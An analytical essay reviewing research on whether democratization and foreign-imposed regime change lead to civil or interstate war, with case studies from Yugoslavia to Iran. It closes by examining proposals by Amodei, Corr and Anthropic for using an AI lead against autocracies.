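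Each republic held its own multiparty elections that year. Yugoslavia as a whole never held any, so few politicians had reason to seek votes from more than one nation. In Croatia, Franjo Tuđman won on a promise of national sovereignty. Belgrade's state-controlled media used his government's treatment of the Serb minority, about an eighth of Croatia's population, to warn that the fascist killings of the Second World War were about to return. Opposition parties accused Milošević of doing too little for Serbs outside Serbia. Croatian Serbs began an armed revolt within months of Croatia's election. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, war followed in both, and in 1992 it spread to Bosnia, where about 100,000 people died.

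Most of Mansfield and Snyder's steps appear clearly here. A communist elite that was losing its old claim to power found a new one in nationalism, the press helped promote it, and rivals competed to appear more nationalist. There is also some evidence about motive. When Croatia's army overran the main Serb-held region of Croatia in August 1995, Serbia did not send its army to stop the attack. A leader who cared above all about those Serbs might have tried, though he might also have judged that he would lose.

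The timing fits less well. Milošević turned to nationalism three years before Serbia held a competitive election, when the people he needed to impress were mostly other communists. He may have seen that mass politics was coming. But in those years the federation was also running out of money and its ruling party was falling apart, and these problems might have broken up the country under any political system.

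Yugoslavia also fits the statistics awkwardly. Its wars were about territory, and Cederman, Hug and Krebs found no effect of democratization on wars of that kind. Yugoslavia fits the later study of elections better, since Croatia's Serbs were a small group that fought for territory after a first competitive vote. It is also unclear how many wars to count. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl note that lists of civil wars differ on whether a war is a fight between particular armed groups or something that happens to a political community as a whole. Yugoslavia had several civil wars under the first definition and something closer to a single collapse under the second. The Ottoman wars raised the same counting problem in the data on external war.

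Neighboring Bulgaria also looked at risk of ethnic conflict. In the 1980s its communist government forced ethnic Turks, roughly a tenth of the population, to take Slavic names. In the summer of 1989 more than 300,000 of them left for Turkey. The party removed its longtime leader, Todor Zhivkov, that November, and at the end of December the new leadership promised to restore the Turks' names and religious rights. Bulgarian nationalists responded with strikes and demonstrations. With its first free election a few months away, the country had an insecure communist elite, a frightened minority with a powerful kin state across the border, and angry crowds from the majority.

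War did not break out. The former communists kept their promise to the Turks and still won the election of June 1990. A party supported mainly by Turks entered parliament, and after the 1991 election neither of the two largest parties had a majority without it.

Bulgaria had some advantages over Yugoslavia. One group made up the great majority of the population, so there was no doubt about which group would govern. Bulgaria also had one army and one parliament, while Yugoslavia's republics already had their own police forces and could become states. The Turkish party sought seats in the existing parliament, not a state of its own. But Bulgaria's elite had already used nationalism once and had every motive the theory describes to use it again. Its leaders chose not to, and the electoral system soon gave Bulgarian politicians a reason to want the Turkish party's votes in parliament. The comparison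 suggests that the danger depends heavily on whether a politician can win by appealing to only one group.

### Reform can also start peace talks

When a country begins to democratize during a civil war, reform may help to end the war. Governments often refuse to negotiate with rebels because doing so would mean treating them as legitimate opponents. Arı (2022) argues in *Democratization as an Impetus for Peace Talks in Civil Wars* that reform weakens this objection. New leaders can blame the war on the old regime. The army and secret police, which tend to want total victory, also lose influence.

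Indonesia is his clearest case. The military had long blocked talks with the Free Aceh Movement, which wanted independence for the province of Aceh. President Suharto resigned in 1998, free elections followed in 1999, and the government held its first talks with the rebels in 2000. After several failures, the two sides signed a peace agreement in 2005. In the Philippines, Corazon Aquino's government opened talks with both communist and secessionist rebels soon after the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fell in 1986.

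To see whether these cases were typical, Arı used data from 1975 to 2013 in which each observation was one government and one rebel group in one year. He counted a country as reforming only if its score rose on two indexes of democracy, one of which was a version of the Polity scale built on Vreeland's corrections. Negotiations took place in 56% of the observations that followed a year of reform, compared with 27% of the others. After he controlled for the length and intensity of the war, the strength of the rebels, changes of leader and other factors, reform was associated with an increase of 14.5 percentage points in the probability of negotiations.

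Judging by his percentages, only about 3% of the observations, fewer than a hundred, followed a reform. Some of those followed the same reform, since a country could be fighting several rebel groups at once. Indonesia was fighting three when Suharto fell. Adding reform to the model improved its predictions only slightly. Arı doesn't claim to have shown that reform causes talks. Whatever makes a society ready for democracy may also make it ready to negotiate. If so, reform is a useful sign that talks are possible, but an outsider who forced a reform could not count on talks following.

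Starting talks also does not guarantee peace. Reform was linked to the start of negotiations but had no clear link to whether they continued. Some rebels see a political opening as a threat. During Spain's transition in the late 1970s, the Basque separatist group ETA increased its attacks in the hope of provoking a military coup. In Sierra Leone, rebels attacked polling stations to stop people from voting, although talks followed the election.

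### Is the evidence stronger than for external war?

The evidence linking political transitions to civil war is stronger than the evidence linking them to external war, mainly because most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, which gives researchers many more cases to study. No single country dominates the civil war record as the Ottoman Empire dominates the external war record, and researchers using different measures of political change have found the link.

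The broadest survey of recent work supports a moderate version of the claim. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 cross-country studies, most from the past decade, and found that durable liberal democracies tend to be peaceful at home and that hybrid regimes, his term for mixed regimes, are more prone to conflict. He calls the pacifying effect of democracy modest, and it varies with the type of democracy, the type of conflict and other conditions in the country. However, *The Domestic Democratic Peace in the Middle East* (2016) reports that mixed regimes were not especially prone to civil war, either in the Middle East or worldwide. Vreeland's objection also applies to any of the reviewed studies that rely on the full Polity scale, because a review can't correct an error that many of its studies share.

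The average country does not seem to become more violent after it democratizes. *Breaking bad or making amends?* compares countries that democratized with others that had not, using data on 160 countries from 1919 to 2021. Protests and strikes fell and stayed lower. Revolutions and assassinations also seemed to fall, but the decline could not be distinguished from no change until more than ten years had passed. If democratization usually set off major violence, the estimates for the first decade should have shown an increase. These averages could still hide a serious danger in a minority of weak or divided countries, and they are weak evidence about political openings that never led to democracy.

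The best-supported finding in the civil-war research is therefore broader than Mansfield and Snyder's theory. Regimes that are half-open or changing quickly have more civil wars, whether they are moving toward democracy or away from it. It is less certain that democratization itself causes these wars, and the evidence that nationalist elites usually link the two comes mostly from cases such as Yugoslavia. Someone deciding whether to encourage a political opening should worry more about civil war than about the country invading a neighbor, and should look first for armed factions and for politicians who need the votes of only one group.

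A civil war can also become partly a war between countries. This happened in Yugoslavia once other governments had recognized Bosnia and Croatia as independent states, and the Correlates of War Project lists some of the fighting in Bosnia in 1992 as an interstate war. Foreign armies may also enter a civil war, or start one by removing a government, but that is a separate question from what happens when a country democratizes on its own.

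## What happens when outsiders bring about the change of regime?

When one state overthrows another's government, the target country rarely becomes a democracy, and its risk of civil war rises. The effect on war between states is less clear. Imposing a new government on a defeated enemy seems to make the peace last longer, but replacing an unfriendly government in other circumstances has done little to improve relations and has often made them worse.

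To change regimes, outsiders have used, roughly from most to least forceful, invasion, threats of invasion, covert action, sanctions, offers of benefits, and help for the regime's domestic opponents. Most of the statistical research covers the first three, which political scientists call foreign-imposed regime change. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes 2013) counts a case whenever one government removes another country's effective leader by force or coercion and the country stays formally independent. Such a change may replace one dictator with another, so the low rate of democratization partly reflects what the interveners wanted.

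### Interveners choose their targets

*Regime Change Doesn't Work* (Downes, 2011) reports that more than 40% of the states that go through a foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) gives a figure of about 20% per decade for countries in which the United States did not try to change the government during the Cold War. Imposed regime change may not explain the whole difference, because governments do not pick their targets at random, and the countries they pick may already have been more likely to have a civil war.

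If interveners tend to pick fragile states, comparing their targets with other states can make intervention look more harmful than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that fragile states have a 40% chance of civil war in any decade and solid states have a 10% chance. If 80% of the targets are fragile, 34% of them will have a civil war within a decade even if intervention has no effect. If only 25% of the other states are fragile, the rate among them will be 17.5%. The targets would have civil wars about twice as often because more of them were fragile to begin with.

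The bias can also make an intervener's methods look more effective than they are, for example if a government acts only when a popular opposition is ready to take over.

The usual remedy is matching, in which researchers pair each target with states of similar wealth, ethnic makeup and political history that outsiders left alone, then compare what happened to them afterward. This is much better than a raw comparison, but it can adjust only for recorded differences. For example, if an intelligence agency acted on a rumor that an army was about to mutiny, researchers couldn't match on that rumor because no dataset would include it.

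### Can an invader impose democracy?

Monten and Downes used matching to study 70 regime changes from the twentieth century, including coups and coerced resignations as well as invasions. On average, the targets made little progress toward democracy compared with similar states, and were no more likely to become stable democracies. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (2012), summarizes this work and adds that intervening democracies got no better results than autocracies, and that the United States did no better than other democracies.

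Outcomes varied widely around the average. Interventions that removed a leader but left the rest of the regime in place did worst. A leader who owes his position to a foreign power often has few supporters at home, so he has good reason to avoid a free election. Interveners did better when they took steps to build new institutions, such as sponsoring elections, but only where conditions already favored democracy. These conditions were a developed economy, few ethnic divisions and some earlier experience of representative government. Interveners also succeeded when they restored a democracy that a war had interrupted, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but those cases provide little evidence about creating democracy where none existed.

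The evidence that building institutions helps is weaker than it first appears. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that the link is strong across all 6,618 observations but significant only at the 10% level in the matched comparison. At that level, chance alone would produce a link that strong up to one time in ten. Peceny agrees that the matched result deserves more weight, because most of the 6,618 observations come from countries that may not resemble the targets.

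Peceny is less happy with the list of cases. It leaves out military interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one that ended in the Dayton agreement on Bosnia, and American efforts to reform allied governments in the Philippines and El Salvador, which seem to have made both countries more democratic without deposing anyone. But it also omits failures, such as the American-backed rebellion in Angola, because they did not bring down a government. Peceny suspects that adding all these cases would not change the overall result much, though he can't be sure.

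If these conditions have been identified correctly, they pose a problem for anyone who hopes to spread democracy by force, because the governments that outsiders can most easily overthrow are those of weak and poor countries, which are the least likely to become democracies afterward.

### Civil war after an invasion

Peic and Reiter, in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (2011), studied whether civil wars tended to begin within five years of a foreign-imposed regime change. When the change followed a war between states, it made a civil war more than eight times as likely to begin. If a country's ordinary risk is 2% a year, an eightfold increase raises it to 16% a year, or about 58% over five years.

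Their explanation is that invasions break the machinery of government. *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (Reiter 2011) describes how. Bombing and ground combat wreck the capital and the power grid, and the victor disbands the army and bars experienced officials from their jobs. People then have more reason to rebel, because the new government can't provide water or electricity, and less reason to fear punishment. In Iraq after 2003, the American occupiers dismissed the regular army and the officials who belonged to the ruling Baath Party, and an insurgency and a sectarian war followed.

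Peic and Reiter found that two conditions were virtually necessary for an imposed change to cause a civil war, though even together they did not make one certain. The change had to follow a war between states, and it had to replace the country's political institutions as well as its leader. Together with Monten and Downes's findings, this means that an invader who replaces only the leader seldom brings about democracy, while one who replaces the institutions gives democracy a chance but also creates the conditions for civil war.

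The finding about institutions is somewhat uncertain, because a different measure of institutional change had no significant link to civil war. Peic and Reiter also could not confirm that occupation troops raise the risk of civil war, although Reiter thinks that few things win more support for an insurgency than foreign soldiers in the streets.

In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) used a longer record, covering two centuries, and also found that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. But O'Rourke notes that in Downes's research the danger does not depend on whether the change followed a war. Downes blames the position of the new leader, who has to please both a foreign sponsor and his own people, and who gives his people a grievance when he does what the sponsor wants. On this view, even a quick and nearly bloodless coup can be dangerous.

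Sometimes the civil violence is part of the regime change itself. After a Romanian invasion brought down Hungary's communist government in 1919, the new ruler, Miklós Horthy, carried out a "White Terror" that killed about 5,000 people.

### Peace between former enemies

The best evidence in favor of imposed regime change concerns war between states. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, studied how long peace lasted after each ceasefire in wars between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the winner had imposed a new government on the loser. This benefit persisted if the new government was a democracy but faded over time if it was a puppet. The strength of the ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted.

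One objection is that winners can usually impose a government only after a crushing victory, and a crushed enemy may stay peaceful whoever governs it. Lo and colleagues tried to account for this possibility by testing for the effects of shifts in the balance of power and of what each side learned about the other during the war. But the effects of a total defeat are hard to separate from those of the new government that comes with it. Reiter correctly observed in 2011 that neither Afghanistan nor Iraq was about to attack its neighbors, but this was at least partly because both were too weak and too busy with insurgents.

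Downes, by contrast, found that regime change imposed from outside does not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and its target. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), he and O'Rourke found that it damages relations more often than it improves them, and they used the wars in Congo to show why.

In 1997 Rwanda and Uganda helped the rebel leader Laurent Kabila overthrow the dictator of Zaire, which Kabila renamed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many Congolese saw him as a foreign puppet, and in July 1998 he ordered the foreign troops to leave. Within weeks Rwanda and Uganda sent their armies back to support a new rebellion, and Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent theirs to defend him. In little more than a year, the attempt to install a friendly government had led to one of the largest wars in African history.

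Both sets of findings can be right because they come from different comparisons. Lo and colleagues compare wars that ended in regime change with wars that ended otherwise, so the two countries in each pair had already fought each other. Downes also includes many targets that were not at war with the intervener, where there was less hostility for a regime change to reduce. Imposed regime change may therefore help keep the peace after a war, but this benefit is a poor reason to start a war.

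### West Germany, Japan and Libya

People who believe that outsiders can impose democracy usually cite West Germany and Japan. In both countries the occupiers purged the old leadership, sponsored elections and oversaw a new constitution. Both became stable democracies, and neither has since had a civil war or gone back to war with its former enemies.

Both also had the advantages that Monten and Downes identify. They were industrial societies with little ethnic division, and they had competitive party politics in the 1920s. The war had destroyed their cities but not all of their administration. The Americans governed Japan through its own civil servants and kept the emperor on his throne, so orders from Tokyo still had an effect in the provinces. The new leaders also had their own reason to side with the United States, because they feared the Soviet Union.

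The occupations also removed the danger that Mansfield and Snyder's theory predicts when politicians in a half-reformed state can win support by threatening foreigners. A German politician in 1947 could make such threats but had no army to carry them out, and West Germany did not get one until 1955. Japan's 1947 constitution renounced war, and foreign troops occupied the country until 1952. Other governments controlled both countries' borders and defense during the stage that Mansfield and Snyder consider most dangerous. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how a great power would behave if it began to democratize with its own army intact.

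Libya had almost none of these advantages. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled since 1969, had banned political parties and kept formal institutions too weak to challenge him. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the interveners did not occupy the country afterward. Libyans elected a parliament in July 2012, which might have begun a transition, but the militias that had won the war kept their weapons. By 2014 rival governments were fighting each other. An analysis in Fortune (January 2026) describes the result as civil war, fragmentation and militia rule, with a struggle over sovereignty that continues.

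The lack of an occupation explains at most part of this, because the United States occupied both Iraq and Afghanistan and the outcomes there were hardly better. Still, an outside power that destroys the only authority in a country and then leaves has no way of deciding who gets the weapons.

### Threats of force

An intervener can avoid some of this damage if the government yields before fighting begins. In September 1994 American aircraft carrying troops were already on their way to Haiti when its military rulers agreed to step down. The troops landed without a fight, and Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president whom the army had overthrown in 1991, returned the following month. In 1996 he handed power to an elected successor.

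This case fits Peic and Reiter's data. They found no civil war that began within five years of an outsider installing a democracy without a war. Haiti's troubles came later, however. Aristide returned to office after the disputed elections of 2000, and an armed rebellion drove him out in 2004. The threat had restored an elected president, but it could not create courts or police that his opponents trusted.

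Cases like Haiti are also rare. O'Rourke explains that this is because a government that refuses to give in, even though it is usually much weaker than the great power threatening it, tends to have a strong motive. For example, meeting the demand might make it lose its main supporters or leave the country undefended. Threats therefore work best on leaders with somewhere safe to go and little to lose by leaving, and worst on those who expect prison or death if they step down.

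### Covert action

By O'Rourke's count, the United States tried to change foreign governments 64 times covertly and six times openly between 1947 and 1989. Its covert methods included coups, assassination plots, election meddling and aid to rebels. Forces it backed took power in 25 of the 64 covert cases, or 39%.

Few of these operations aimed to bring about democracy. About 12% tried to start a democratic revolution in an authoritarian state, while nearly 11% tried to replace an elected government with an autocrat. Most of the rest sought to replace one dictator with another or to help a favored party win an election.

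The table gives the raw figures for the ten years after an attempt. It also gives the results when O'Rourke matched each target with two very similar states that the United States had not targeted. A mass killing here means that agents of the state intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group.

| Outcome within ten years | No covert attempt | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed | After matching |
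|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarized dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% | Higher risk after failed attempts only |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% | Higher risk after failed attempts only |
| Mass killing by the state | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% | Higher risk after failed attempts; unclear after successful ones |
| Average change in Polity score | +0.73 | −0.79 | +1.51 | No consistent effect |

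Matching reduces the estimated effect on disputes with the United States but not the effect on civil war. In the raw data, 35.2% of all targets had a dispute with the United States within ten years. O'Rourke's matched model implies that a covert attempt would raise the risk for a state that started at 5.2% to about 26%. The effect is still large, but part of the raw gap arose because the United States picked countries it was already quarreling with. For civil war, the same calculation raises a state's risk from 20% to about 47%, an increase no smaller than the raw difference.

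The difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts may partly reflect which states were targeted. In his review in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Ryan Grauer notes that the United States was most likely to succeed against weak democracies allied with it. Its failures included long campaigns against the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, where conflict was likely with or without the CIA. O'Rourke matched on alliances and past disputes, which should remove some of these differences between targets but probably not all of them. She also points out that many operations sent weapons to groups already fighting a civil war, so the same local conflict may have led to both the operation and the war.

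Even the successful operations did not get the United States what it wanted. The new governments were no less likely than others to get into disputes with the United States, and they did not vote with it more often at the United Nations or trade with it more. O'Rourke argues that they faced the same pressures as the governments they replaced. A new leader could defy his sponsor or his own public. About half of the leaders the United States installed covertly later lost power through a coup, revolution or assassination. Jenna Jordan, another reviewer in the roundtable, objects that a lack of disputes does not show whether a government's policy preferences changed. O'Rourke accepts this but defends her measures as reasonable stand-ins.

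Jon Lindsay, who also reviewed the book, expects new tools for interfering in foreign elections to lead to more attempts but a lower rate of success. He reasons that when interference costs little, governments will try it even when they care little about the outcome, and will put less effort into making it work.

### Sanctions and conditional benefits

Sanctions have a better record of changing a government's policies than of changing who governs. A dictator can give up a weapons program and stay in power, but he risks losing power if he allows free elections. Reiter credits sanctions and inspections with essentially eliminating Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and international pressure with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programs. Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi both stayed in power until foreign armies or aircraft helped remove them.

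Sanctions can also lead to war between states when the target sees force as the only way to escape them. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders decided to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia before their reserves ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

Offers of benefits carry less of this risk because a government that turns them down is no worse off. The largest example was the European Union's offer of membership to the former communist countries, on condition that they become stable democracies. In 1997 the EU declined to open membership talks with Slovakia, mainly because Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's government was mistreating its opponents. Slovak opposition parties campaigned on the country's isolation, formed a government after the 1998 election and took Slovakia into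 the EU in 2004, without a civil war or a war with a neighbor.

But Slovakia already held elections that a government could lose, so the EU gave voters a reason to remove Mečiar without having to create a way to do it. EU membership was also an unusually large reward, and the EU had less influence over a country after it joined. Hungary also joined in 2004, and the EU had great difficulty stopping Viktor Orbán's government from weakening the courts and the press after 2010.

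### Support for domestic movements

Popular movements have a much better record of producing democracy than foreign armies do. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Countries were also far more likely to be democracies five years after a nonviolent success than after a violent one, and less likely to have a civil war in the following decade.

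Chenoweth and Stephan think the size of a campaign explains much of the difference. Many more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large crowd is likely to include relatives and neighbors of the police. Soldiers who might fire on armed rebels may refuse to fire on such a crowd.

Selection is a problem here as well. People may choose peaceful protest where they think the regime is already weakening, and take up arms where they see no other chance. If so, the circumstances, rather than the method, explain some of the advantage of nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth later found that these campaigns succeeded much less often in the 2010s than in earlier decades, so the older figures probably overstate the chances of a movement today.

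This doesn't mean that outsiders can produce such a movement. Chenoweth and Stephan found that support from foreign governments helped armed campaigns but had no clear effect on whether nonviolent ones succeeded. Foreign support can even do harm if it lets the regime call its opponents foreign agents. O'Rourke raises the related difficulty that people may be able to change their government without outside help if most of them already want what the outside power wants.

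Serbia in 2000 is the most encouraging case. Western governments gave money, equipment and training to opposition parties, independent media and the student movement Otpor. Slobodan Milošević lost the presidential election in September, tried to force a second round, and conceded in October after crowds stormed parliament and the police mostly stood aside. NATO's bombing of Serbia the year before had forced his troops out of Kosovo but had not removed him from power. Like Slovakia, though, Serbia had legal opposition parties and an election for them to win. An outsider who tried to copy this in a country with one legal party would first need to help create those conditions.

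Secret aid to dissidents has done much worse. *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, an essay O'Rourke co-wrote, puts the success rate of US attempts during the Cold War at about 10%. Many of those dissidents were armed groups in closed communist states, with fewer members than a mass movement and no election to contest.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

The United States used open force against two sitting governments in early 2026, with very different results.

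In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him and his wife to the United States. Within weeks his successor was cooperating with Washington, according to The SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026). IPS's *Regime Change* (2026), an opinion article from April, describes the government in Caracas as having little choice but to submit to most American demands. The operation clearly changed Venezuela's policy. But it removed the leader and left his regime in place, and in the earlier cases that approach was the least likely to lead to democracy.

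Brownlee's *Foreign-imposed Regime Change and the American War in Afghanistan* counts Panama among the successes. When the United States invaded in 1989 and captured the dictator Manuel Noriega, it installed Guillermo Endara, the apparent winner of an election that Noriega had annulled that year. Venezuela's opposition had also published tallies showing that it won the 2024 presidential election, but Washington chose to deal with Maduro's successor.

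Iran's government looked weaker than Venezuela's. Its currency had collapsed, and the largest protests since 1979 had spread to more than two hundred cities before a crackdown killed thousands of people. On February 28 the United States and Israel launched strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the defense minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. The attack came two days after Oman's foreign minister said a negotiated deal was within reach.

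Democracy was at most one of several aims of the campaign against Iran. President Trump told Iranians to "seize control of your destiny" and promised to topple the Islamic Republic. But Phenomenal World's *The Venezuela Illusion* (2026) points out that Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the campaign as a pre-emptive strike. Rubio and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said its main purpose was to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile programs and weaken its navy.

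The regime did not collapse after the strikes. Writing in late May, the SAIS Observer attributed its survival to the institutions that the Islamic Republic had built over 47 years. O'Rourke's history suggests another reason. During the Cold War, American leaders generally acted only when they could identify a group that could govern and had support in the country. Iran's protesters had shown that millions of people wanted a different government, but they had no organization that could take over the ministries or the army once the regime's leaders were dead.

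## What has been proposed for using an AI advantage against autocracies?

The best-known plans for using a lead in AI against autocracies rely much less on force than the American operations in Venezuela and Iran did. Most would contain autocracies or bargain with them. Amodei also hopes that AI will help people inside autocracies win democracy for themselves, and Corr developed this idea into a plan for China. Neither proposes overthrowing a government by force or explains how a country would get from the end of an autocracy to a stable democracy.

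Writers on the subject often run five aims together:

- staying ahead, which means building better AI than the autocracies have and denying them the means to catch up;
- deterring attack, by being too strong to be worth attacking;
- bargaining with benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth, in return for better behavior;
- opening closed information systems, so that a government can no longer control what its people read or say to each other;
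- removing a regime, whether by force, by covert action or by helping its opponents.

Mansfield and Snyder's warning applies mainly to the aims of opening access to information and removing regimes, because both would weaken autocratic rule. It applies to the other aims only if outside pressure unintentionally destabilizes a government.

### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI on its own to favor democracy or peace, and he thinks it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. He notes that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalize China, and that the internet may have helped autocrats more than their opponents. He concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields,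 can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies.

His "current guess" at the best way to get there is an entente strategy, a name he takes from a paper that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had not yet published. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
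2. The coalition uses this lead to achieve military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to accept the bargain than to keep fighting a stronger opponent.

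Amodei doesn't make clear how much the adversaries would have to concede. He says they would "give up competing with democracies", which China could do without changing its political system. But he also calls this the same bargain that everyone else gets, which is the benefits in return for supporting the promotion of democracy. The first, narrower reading fits the essay better, because Amodei later says that even complete success would leave the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each country unresolved.

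Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies stay dominant. He does not discuss the wars in Moldova, Georgia, Tajikistan and Nagorno-Karabakh that followed the Soviet Union's breakup that year.

### How free information might weaken an autocracy

Amodei relies mostly on information to promote democracy inside each country. Democracies with better AI could counter autocracies' propaganda and might be able to offer people living under them news and AI services that their governments cannot block or monitor. He thinks democracies probably would not need to spread their own propaganda. He expects the effect to be gradual and thinks better health and education will help, since both tend to go with less support for authoritarian leaders.

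His main argument concerns common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Suppose 70% of Marovians want their ruler gone, but each will protest only if most other people seem likely to join in. If they believe only 20% of the country wants him gone, nobody protests. A trustworthy source that published the true figure could bring people into the streets without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler.

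Amodei cites Srđa Popović, a leader of the Otpor movement in Serbia, as someone who knows how to do this. He imagines a superhuman AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket, which dictators could not censor. This comes close to removing a regime, and a ruler who lost power this way might see little difference, although the country's own citizens would be the ones to do it.

The comparison with Serbia also shows where the argument is weakest. Even if an AI taught Popović's methods to every citizen of a one-party state, they would still lack the legal opposition parties and winnable election that Otpor had. They could also learn that most people want the ruler gone without learning whom most people want instead.

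### What Corr added

Three months later Corr, a political scientist who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, presented Amodei's essay as a plan that could "peacefully democratize China and other autocratic states". He attributed the plan to Amodei, but several of its most important parts are Corr's own.

Amodei's description of the entente strategy refers to "adversaries" without naming them. Corr named China and proposed sharing the civilian benefits of AI with it only if it stopped aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. He also expected uncensored information to produce a Chinese movement strong enough to win democratic reforms, whereas Amodei had predicted only that such information would gradually tilt the world toward democracy.

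Corr also suggested offering autocracies access to AI in exchange for reform. He thought that if AI became as powerful as some people expect, it could bring such unimaginable gains in health, education and wealth that autocracies might agree to democratic reforms, or lift their own censorship before anyone had broken through it.

Corr also wanted the democracies to have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, whereas Amodei thought a temporary advantage might be enough. Corr called for the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force and put the strategy into effect within months, because he thought the decisive breakthrough might be only five years away.

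None of this involves force against the Chinese government. But Corr's plan ends when the reformers succeed. He doesn't discuss who would command the army after that, how new parties would compete, or what China's neighbors should do in the meantime.

### Would an autocrat accept the bargain?

Bargaining with an autocracy and opening it up work against each other. Beijing has less reason to accept Corr's terms if it expects the democracies to break its censorship afterward, and Chinese officials can read his published article.

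An invented example shows how this affects the bargain. Suppose that Marovia's ruler values staying in power at 100 and the benefits of foreign AI at 10. If he refuses the bargain, he has an 80% chance of staying in power, so refusing is worth 80. If he accepts and the coalition leaves him alone, his chance rises to 90%, so accepting is worth 90 + 10 = 100. If he accepts and the coalition then breaks his censorship, his chance falls to 50%, so accepting is worth 50 + 10 = 60. He should accept only if he thinks the coalition is more likely than not to leave him alone.

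Corr could reply that AI will offer far more than this. If the ruler valued the benefits at 30 instead of 10, accepting would be worth at least 80 to him even if the coalition was certain to break his censorship, so he would lose nothing by accepting. But better medicine and faster growth mostly benefit the population, while the ruler is the one who would lose power, so the benefits might have to be enormous to outweigh the risk for him. He might also remember that Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs and was later overthrown.

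A coalition could make the bargain more attractive by promising not to interfere in Marovia's politics, but keeping that promise would mean giving up the part of the strategy meant to bring democracy.

### Amodei's position in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that autocracies are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He fears that armed drones and AI surveillance could remove this limit. Even if several countries had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still repress its own citizens, who would have no such AI to defend themselves.

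If he is right, autocracies will become harder to change from within, because mass protests often succeed when police and soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. That is a reason to act early, and to doubt that free information would be enough against a government that already had such AI.

His first recommendation is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. His second is to give democracies the AI they need to resist autocracies. As part of this, he writes that democracies' intelligence services should be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is the closest he comes to calling for the removal of a regime. The phrase could cover anything from sabotaging a weapons program to backing a coup, and he doesn't say which he means. His stated purposes are to defend democracies, contain autocracies and limit their abuse of AI.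 He may mean no more than that, but such work can easily turn into the kind of covert action that has often left the target country more violent.

Amodei also wants limits on what democracies do with AI. He would let them use it for national defense in every way except ones that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate, and would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this. He would permit fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only under close oversight, because he fears that a handful of people could control an army of drones. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he thinks should count as crimes against humanity.

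These limits mostly protect the citizens of democracies from their own governments. It is less clear what they would allow a democracy to do to people abroad. An AI campaign to persuade millions of Russians that their government must go would use an autocrat's methods on another country's citizens. Amodei's rule and the taboo he proposes both seem to forbid this, but he does not discuss the case.

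He also describes, as a possible conclusion, the stronger view that autocracy may become unacceptable in the age of powerful AI, just as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. He does not say how existing autocracies would end.

### A lead with no change of regime

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is more modest than either essay by the company's chief executive. It compares a future in which American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's with one in which the two are nearly level. Anthropic thinks the United States can secure the larger lead by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, and preventing them from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in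 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic wants this lead to deter aggression and to gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also hopes a world running on American AI would make it harder for autocracies to violate people's rights. But it doesn't call for a change of government in China, and it says it hopes for peaceful relations. Its good scenario leaves the Communist Party in power, so Anthropic has no transition to discuss.

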